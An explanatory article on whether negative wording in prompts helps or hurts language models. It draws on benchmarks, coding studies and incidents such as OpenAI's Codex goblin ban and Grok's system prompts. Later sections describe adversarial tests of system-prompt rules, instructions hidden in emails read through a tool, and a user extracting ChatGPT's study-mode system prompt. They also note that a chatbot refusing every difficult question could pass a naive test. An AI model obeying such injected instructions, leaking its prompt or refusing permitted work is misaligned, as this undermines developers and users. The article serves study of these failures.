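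"Do not use more or fewer than N words" also lowers some models' scores more than others'. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 averaged 68% with either that sentence or the positive one. The other eight models averaged 43% with the positive sentence and 28% with the prohibition. Stronger models may handle ordinary negatives better, though Opus fell to 24.0% with "Use no word count except N".

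The low scores don't seem to come from ambiguous wording. Five people judged six of the ten wordings: the plain positive instruction and the five with the lowest scores. For each wording, at least 90% of their judgements were that it required exactly N words. They agreed unanimously that both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required this, yet the models did 12.2 points worse with the second.

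These results concern the position of a number within one sentence. They don't show where to put a prohibition in a long prompt, and Google's guides to Gemini 3 disagree about that. Google Cloud recommends putting negative constraints at the end, because the model may drop them if they come too early. Google's 2026 Japanese guide recommends putting important constraints at the beginning.

### A required word that models left out

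In a second experiment, *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* tested an instruction that named a keyword and required each answer to contain it exactly once, again comparing three wordings. Averaged over six models, compliance was 77.4% with the positive wording, 55.3% with a direct negative and 44.3% with "avoid".

The models mostly failed by omitting the word. Across seven models, the share of answers without it rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid", while the share that repeated it fell from 7.5% to 2.5%. The models apparently treated a requirement to use the word once as closer to a ban.

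Putting the word in a negative sentence made the models use it less, even when they were supposed to use it, which is roughly the opposite of what the pink elephant warning predicts. GPT-4o mini complied in 70.3% of answers with the positive wording and 9.3% with "avoid", while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.0% and 91.0%. However, the comparison is with a positive request for the word, so the word may still have appeared more often than if the prompt had not mentioned it.

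In another test, by contrast, negative wording did better on average. The model had to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, with certain fields and no other text. Six models averaged 13.1% with the positive instruction and 20.6% with "avoid". Nearly all of the rise came from GPT-4o mini, which went from 7.0% to 55.0%, while the other five averaged about 14% with both. A prompt writer therefore can't assume that wording that helps one model will help another.

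### Constraints that go against a model's habits

Programming is a useful comparison because software can check whether code follows a rule. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models twelve coding tasks, each with six constraints, two of which went against what Tang expected models to do by default. In 247 complete runs, the models followed 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of those that went against the expected defaults.

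Two tasks about styling web pages accounted for 36 of the 47 failures. In one, the instruction was to use CSS Modules, which keep styles in separate files, and not to use Tailwind, a popular styling library. This instruction combines a prohibition with a goal, as OpenAI recommends, but models broke it in 17 of 21 runs. They usually did so by writing the styles directly into the main code, rather than by using Tailwind.

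The same task also required a single output file, so following both constraints may have been impossible. Tang acknowledges this conflict. The task is therefore a poor measure of how well models follow instructions, but a useful warning that a positive instruction can be as impractical as a negative one.

Tang suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because, with a prohibition, the model must suppress something it was already inclined to do. The experiment didn't compare positive and negative wordings of the same constraint. Many of the unusual constraints were prohibitions while many of the ordinary ones were requests, so the gap between 99.8% and 90.5% could come from the models' habits, the wording or both. The models never broke the ordinary restrictions on which outside libraries they could use, which suggests that a restriction is easy to follow when it doesn't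 conflict with a habit.

Tang did vary the length of the constraints, writing the same ones as full sentences, as short phrases and as tags such as "NO TW" for "no Tailwind". Compliance was 97.0%, 96.3% and 97.2%, respectively. So for these tasks, a two-word tag worked about as well as a sentence, whereas wording had large effects in WISE. But compliance was already so high that there was little room for improvement, and every version used the same technical terms.

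In a smaller experiment, Tang gave Claude Opus eight more prohibitions, most of them with a substitute, such as printing messages instead of using Python's logging module. Opus obeyed seven of them in all nine runs of the relevant task but broke the eighth, a ban on Python's urllib package, every time.

The suggested substitute for urllib was a socket, a basic network connection. Opus used a socket to connect to websites, but the program also had to split web addresses into their parts, which a socket can't do, so Opus used a function from urllib for that. Tang also suggests that the ban may have been too broad, since it covered the whole package rather than just the part that makes web requests. A writer who offers a substitute should check that it can do everything the forbidden item would have done.

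### When no positive equivalent exists

Some prohibitions have no exact positive version. For example, "Recommend a European city other than Paris" allows hundreds of answers, while "Recommend Rome" allows only one and "Recommend a small city by the sea" rules out many the writer would have accepted. Any list of permitted answers short enough for a prompt will leave some out.

A positive instruction also doesn't exclude anything unless it contains a word such as "only". A model told to discuss a games console and its maker can do so and still list the games. The rewrite in *Prompt Engineering* prevents this with "Only discuss", which prohibits everything the sentence doesn't list. This wording keeps the games out of the prompt, but it can also make the output too narrow.

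The game of Taboo is an extreme case, because the point is to avoid certain words, and nobody could list all the words that a description may contain. When Candussio and colleagues listed the forbidden words, Gemma 3 4B followed the rules far more often.

Prohibitions have a different weakness when the writer wants variety, because the model can avoid everything prohibited and still repeat its next most likely choice. In a sample prompt for web design, Anthropic tells the model to avoid overused fonts such as Inter, Roboto and Arial, then adds that it still tends to choose the same fonts, such as Space Grotesk.

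The arithmetic is simple. If the model avoids a forbidden option $x$ but otherwise keeps its preferences, the new probability of another option $y$ is

$$P(y \mid \text{not } x) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(x)}$$

Suppose a model would choose Inter 60% of the time, Space Grotesk 20% of the time and some other font the rest of the time. Forbidding Inter raises Space Grotesk to 50%. This can happen without priming, since the prompt might never have mentioned Space Grotesk. Forbidding Space Grotesk too would help, but the list would keep growing as other fonts became the most common choice.

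"Choose a distinctive font" is positive, but a model can follow it and still pick the same font every time. "Use Garamond" gives a clear goal but no variety. A developer who wants different fonts could have a program pick one at random and put its name in the prompt, so that the model gets a positive instruction that is easy to follow.

Safety rules often need a prohibition as well as a goal. For software agents that handle payments, Anthropic recommends telling Claude to prepare a payment request and let a person release the payment. The recommended instructions also tell Claude never to send a payment itself, even when a person claims to have approved it. Without that prohibition, the model could treat preparing a request as the usual procedure and make an exception when a payment is urgent. Anthropic adds that the instructions don't enforce anything, and advises developers who never want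 an agent to pay to give it no tool that can move money.

### An easy rewrite: "no markdown"

Many chatbots default to markdown, a notation that uses asterisks for bold text and hash signs for headings. OpenAI, for example, notes in its guide to GPT-6 that GPT-6 Astra tends to produce lists, tables and markdown. Since these models are already likely to use markdown, naming it in a prohibition can make it only a little more likely. If a positive instruction works better here, the reason is more likely to be that it gives the model a goal than that it avoids mentioning markdown.

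Anthropic's replacement for "no markdown", a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs", describes a familiar kind of writing and should be easy to follow. But the two instructions aren't equivalent. The replacement permits a bold word in the middle of a paragraph, even though bold is markdown, and rules out a list even if it's written without markdown symbols.

The best rewrite depends on why the writer dislikes markdown. If the answers look fragmented, the writer could use:

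> Write in paragraphs, and explain how each point follows from the one before.

If the problem is that an app shows the asterisks instead of bold text, paragraphs are beside the point. A better instruction would be:

> Write plain text that will look right in an ordinary text message. If you need a list, put each item on its own line.

The second sentence gives the model another way to do what markdown would have done. Similarly, in a sample prompt on mathematical notation, Anthropic asks for plain text, forbids LaTeX by name, and then tells the model to write "/" for division and "^" for exponents. This avoids the problem in Tang's urllib task, where the substitute could do only half of what was needed.

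Anthropic advises writers who want less markdown in the output to remove it from the prompt too, because a model may imitate the prompt's style. This would be priming by example, so a prompt full of bullet points could encourage more of them even if the word "markdown" never appears.

Some models may not need an instruction about formatting. Anthropic warns that its long sample prompt against markdown can remove useful structure from the answers of Claude Fable 5.1, which already uses less formatting than earlier models. Comparing a few answers with and without the instruction would show whether it removes too much. If stray asterisks are the only problem, a program can delete them more reliably than any prompt.

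### A harder rewrite: "don't mention competitors"

Suppose a company that makes running shoes doesn't want its chatbot to mention other brands. The obvious positive version is "only discuss our shoes", which works for a question about sizes. But if a customer says an old pair from another brand was too narrow, the chatbot might refuse to use that information, even though it would help find a shoe that fits.

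Listing the rival brands would make the prohibition clearer, but would also put all their names into every conversation. Niu and colleagues found that mentioning a word, even irrelevantly, usually makes it more likely. A general term such as "other brands" keeps the names out, though the model then has to infer what counts as one.

It helps to separate customers who ask about another brand from those who don't. Suppose that 5% of them ask, and that without any instruction the chatbot names a rival in 80% of its replies to these customers and 0.5% of its replies to everyone else. Rivals then appear in about 4.5% of all replies:

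$$0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.005 \approx 0.045$$

Now suppose that a prohibition halves the higher rate but doubles the lower one. It backfires for 95% of customers, yet the total still falls to about 3%. The company could reduce the total further, to about 2.5%, by having software add the prohibition only when a customer's message names another brand.

A good instruction for the difficult 5% should tell the chatbot what to do with the question. The replacement on OpenAI's help page offers a model, because it refers users to a help article instead of asking for their passwords. For the shoe company, it might become:

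> Help customers choose and use our running shoes. If a customer asks about another brand, answer the part about our shoes and say that you can't compare them with other brands. You may use what customers tell you about shoes they already own to suggest a size or fit.

This version still contains a restriction and mentions other brands, but it also specifies when the restriction applies, gives an acceptable reply and makes an exception for useful information. These details show what the company wants. If the company objects only to recommendations, it could let the chatbot name a rival when a customer needs a factual answer.

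The best evidence for such a prompt is the Pink Elephant experiment, where a prohibition combined with a substitute topic worked well for GPT-4. It is unknown how much the substitute contributed. A substitute can also introduce its own theme, as the decoy words did in Holtzman and West's stories, but that would do no harm here because the substitute is the company's own product.

To test the new prompt, the company should use two sets of questions, one that mentions other brands and one that doesn't. It should also count refusals and unhelpful answers, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses every difficult question would look like a success.

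### Adding a reason to a prohibition

Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with a longer version explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. Anthropic says Claude can generalize from the explanation. The guide gives no measurements to support this advice either.

The longer version still forbids ellipses by name, so if it works better, the reason isn't that it avoids priming. Its explanation can extend the prohibition to similar cases that the writer didn't think of. A model told that a machine will read the text aloud could also avoid tables, emoji and web addresses.

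Stating both the goal and the specific problem gives the model more information than stating either alone. The goal alone ("Write text that a speech engine can read aloud") might work just as well, but the model may not know that this particular engine has trouble with ellipses.

A reason can also weaken a rule by suggesting when it doesn't apply. If the user asks for a written transcript, the model may decide that ellipses are now acceptable. That would be sensible for punctuation but dangerous for a rule about payments, because someone could persuade the model that the reason no longer holds.

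Some reasons for a rule shouldn't be in the prompt. "Don't mention competitors, because their shoes are cheaper" gives the chatbot a fact that the company would rather hide. Holtzman and West found that information a model must keep secret can still influence what it writes. "Customers come here for advice about our own shoes" explains the same rule without including that fact.

Background information can help. Tamkin and colleagues made Claude 2's decisions less biased by telling it that discrimination was illegal. But that result doesn't show how much the reason itself helped, because telling a model that something is illegal also implies that the model shouldn't do it.

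A direct test would compare the bare prohibition, the prohibition with its reason, the reason alone, and the prohibition with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. In the speech engine example, researchers could count both ellipses and symbols the prompt never mentioned, such as emoji. If the reason reduced only the ellipses, it would have made the model more obedient. If it also reduced the emoji, the model would have used the reason to work out what else wouldn't work when read aloud.

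## What prohibitions in real products show

Developers mostly forbid what a model already does too much, so prohibitions and violations would occur together even if naming a thing never made it more likely. This could explain many of the best-known stories about prohibitions that backfired, which come from companies' system prompts. In these stories, a company forbids something, its chatbot does it anyway, and readers blame the instruction for suggesting it.

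### Developers forbid what models overdo

Suppose 100 chatbots apologise in 30% of their replies and another 900 in 1%. Developers add "don't apologise" to the prompts of 90 chatbots in the first group and, as a precaution, 9 in the second, and this halves the rate of apologies in each of those chatbots. Chatbots with the prohibition will then apologise in 13.7% of their replies, and chatbots without it in 1.3%. Someone comparing chatbots with and without the prohibition would conclude that it made apologies ten times as common, although it had halved them.

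Comparing one chatbot before and after the prohibition can mislead in the opposite direction, making the prohibition look more effective than it is. Developers tend to add a prohibition when complaints are at their worst, and a rate that varies by chance will usually fall after a peak whatever they do. They may also update the model in the same week, which could change the rate too.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Drew Breunig found many "hotfixes" in the 17,000-word system prompt of Anthropic's Claude. These are short passages that address problems discovered after release. Not all of them are prohibitions. One tells Claude that Donald Trump is president, which the model's training data was too old to include.

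Prohibitions are also common in ordinary software. Basmov and colleagues found them in 31% of prompts from public code, and those prompts had about one and a half prohibitions each on average. The researchers say prohibitions show how users counter models' tendencies, such as verbosity and made-up facts.

Only 0.5% of the prohibitions stated a prompt's main task. Most of the others restricted how the model should do a task described elsewhere in the prompt, for example by forbidding extra text around the answer. So most developers who write a prohibition also tell the model what to do, though not necessarily what to do instead of the forbidden thing.

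The sample covers only Python code on GitHub that uses one of two popular interfaces, so it leaves out companies' private prompts. A language model labelled the instructions, and it sometimes counted other restrictions as negative instructions, which would make the 31% too high.

### The goblins in Codex

In late April 2026, people reading OpenAI's published instructions for Codex, its coding agent, noticed a strange prohibition for the model GPT-5.5. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The ban also covered all other animals and creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. OpenAI had included the line twice.

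In a post quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the academic Ethan Mollick reasoned that OpenAI usually keeps the prompt as short as possible, so Codex would probably mention goblins a lot without this line. Someone who believed the popular warning might instead have expected the line to make Codex talk about goblins.

On April 29, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirmed that the habit came before the prohibition. The company had noticed it in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Even after such an increase, a word could still be rare, and OpenAI did not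 find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

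The instructions for this personality called for playful language, which explained part of the habit. The rest came from how OpenAI trained the personality. It used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the score meant to reward nerdiness tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same tasks without those words.

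The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. The company describes a feedback loop in which some of the model's answers about creatures become examples for later training. GPT-5.5's training data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. The Codex ban lists these six creatures. OpenAI checked frogs too, but found that most mentions of them were legitimate.

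OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI employees noticed the words as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added the ban to reduce them.

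The ban can't have created the habit, because the habit also appeared where there was no ban. Arena, a site where people compare models, published a plot of creature words in GPT models' answers and noted that it gave the models no instruction to avoid such words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a 2026 LessWrong post, quotes Arena's statement.

That doesn't show that the ban worked. OpenAI published no rates from which to judge whether it reduced the number of goblins in Codex, left it unchanged or increased it. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who still saw goblins after the update meant to curb them, but that could have happened in any of the three cases.

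### Goblins with and without the Codex prompt

For users who liked the goblins, OpenAI's article provides a command that copies Codex's instructions, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. This makes it easy to test the ban by running the same coding tasks with both sets of instructions. Deleting only one of the two copies of the ban would show whether the repetition matters. Nobody seems to have published either test.

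The closest is an informal experiment in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, which asked five GPT models several short questions, ten times each, with no system prompt and then with the whole Codex prompt. The table shows how many of the ten answers mentioned goblins, first without the prompt and then with it.

| Model | Favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n" | Creature that starts with "G" | What to discuss about fantasy and adventure |
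|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 → 0 | 5 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Overall, the number of answers mentioning goblins fell from 18 to 4 out of 150. The largest drop was in GPT-5.2's answers about its favourite word, from eight out of ten to none. If the prompt had made no difference, the chance of all eight being in the same group of ten would be less than 0.1%.

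However, the Codex prompt contains much more than the ban, and the rest of it can also change a model's favourite word. With the prompt, GPT-5.5 chose "garden" three times instead of nine, and "gumption" seven times instead of none. The ban has nothing to do with gardens, so GPT-5.2 may also have stopped choosing "goblin" for a reason unrelated to the ban.

The only increase was in GPT-5.4's answers about a creature, where goblins went from none to three. Chance alone would put all three in the same group about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of a backfire. The question also told the model to ignore its system prompt and added, "you know what to write". With the Codex prompt in place, the model could have worked out from the ban which creature the user was hinting at. The ban would then have revealed the forbidden word to a model that the user had asked to disobey, which is different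 from a model mentioning goblins by accident.

GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI wrote the ban for, didn't mention goblins in any of its 60 answers, so the experiment can't show how the ban affects it. Its habit was to use creatures as metaphors, such as calling a bug a gremlin, and a one-word answer leaves no room for that. Sixty answers are also too few to study a rare habit. If goblins appeared in 2% of replies, a test would need about 2,300 replies in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 1%.

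The author also asked whether goblins are good or bad. GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten without a system prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.4 went from two "good" answers to ten. So forbidding goblins as a topic didn't make these models negative about goblins, although other parts of the prompt may explain why their answers became more positive.

### A ban on em dashes that later worked

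ChatGPT used the em dash so often that many readers came to see it as a sign of AI writing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, the chatbot used to ignore users who told it to stop. On November 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now obeyed this request when users put it in their custom instructions, a setting for standing preferences. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* quotes him calling it a "small-but-happy win".

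Users named the em dash in their instructions both before and after the change, so naming it can't be enough to make a prohibition fail. The improvement resembles the one in the Pink Elephant experiment, where further training taught models to follow a prohibition they had mostly ignored. But Altman didn't explain in his announcement how OpenAI made the change, and a program that removed the dashes from finished answers could have had the same effect.

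Where the instruction appears may also matter. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* warns that asking ChatGPT to avoid em dashes in an ordinary message may still not work.

The earlier prohibition may have had more effect than users noticed. Suppose it cut the average from ten em dashes per reply to one. If the dashes occur independently, about 63% of replies would still contain at least one, and most users would think that ChatGPT had ignored the instruction. Altman gave no rates for either period, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the improvement was.

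### What stricter wording does

When a prohibition fails, developers often strengthen it. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname, because it didn't have one. The search sometimes found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Willison quotes the company's fix, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added "even when asked". The new lines forbade the search that led to the unwanted name without mentioning the name itself, so they couldn't prime it.

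McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, measured the effect of stricter wording in 32 model configurations. They put a rule in the system prompt, then had a user ask for something that would break it, such as saying a forbidden word. They used three versions of each rule:

1. The first simply stated the rule.
2. The second also ruled out evasions such as encoding the answer, and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule.
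3. The third also prescribed the refusal that the model should give.

On the 99 scenarios that used all three versions, compliance averaged 78.3% with the first, 93.2% with the second and 85.0% with the third. The second version had about two thirds fewer failures than the first.

To pass with the third version, a model had to follow the original rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so one that refused in its own words would fail. The fall therefore doesn't mean that models broke the original rule more often. The models also differed greatly, as these examples show.

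| Model | Rule alone | With added safeguards | With safeguards and a prescribed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.4% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 had little room to improve, while Qwen's compliance more than doubled. But a low initial score didn't guarantee a large gain. In another part of the benchmark, the conflicting instructions were hidden in material, such as an email, that the model read through a tool. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both complied about 31% of the time without a warning about such material. With a detailed warning, Grok's compliance rose to 88.9% and Nova's only to 35.2%.

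Besides being more forceful, the second version of each rule told the model what to do when a user objected. The gain is therefore not evidence that capital letters or repetition would help, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI gained anything by including the goblin ban twice. The users in these scenarios were also trying to get the forbidden thing. A longer prohibition can help much less when the model would hardly ever mention something on its own, and it might add priming.

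Some users made their requests indirectly. If the rule forbade the word "example", for instance, a user might ask for "a couple of examples". Across the first two versions of the rules, average compliance was 83.1% with indirect requests and 85.8% with direct ones. An indirect request is harder to recognise as a conflict because it looks like an ordinary task.

Models obeyed narrow prohibitions on tools more often than broad ones. They complied 89.5% of the time when the rule forbade one tool, 70.4% when it forbade all but specified tools, and 53.2% when it forbade every tool. A developer worried about one action may therefore do better to forbid only that action, though the scenarios may also have differed in other ways.

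### When people read the prohibition

People may read a prohibition, so it can also draw attention to its subject without affecting the model. In February 2025, an instruction in Grok's system prompt briefly kept it from using sources that named Elon Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. Platformer reports that X users discovered the change. xAI reversed it and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

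The instruction may have worked as its author intended, but anyone who read it learned that such sources existed and that someone at xAI wanted Grok to disregard them. Reducing priming inside the model would not have prevented this embarrassment, because it came from people reading the instruction.

xAI had left the prompt readable on purpose. Willison quotes Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok, as writing that users should be able to see what the company asks it to do. Secrecy isn't a reliable alternative, though. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked the chatbot for an exact copy of its instructions. Several approaches produced the same text, which included an order in capitals not to do the user's work for them. A reader could reasonably guess that doing students' homework was something ChatGPT tended to do.

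Publicity can also change the behaviour being measured. After the goblin ban spread on social media, users began trying to get GPT models to talk about goblins. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes asking GPT-5.5 about a goblin it had mentioned and saying they liked it, after which goblins appeared in every other turn. Anyone counting goblins in conversations from after the ban became public would need to exclude mentions that users had encouraged.
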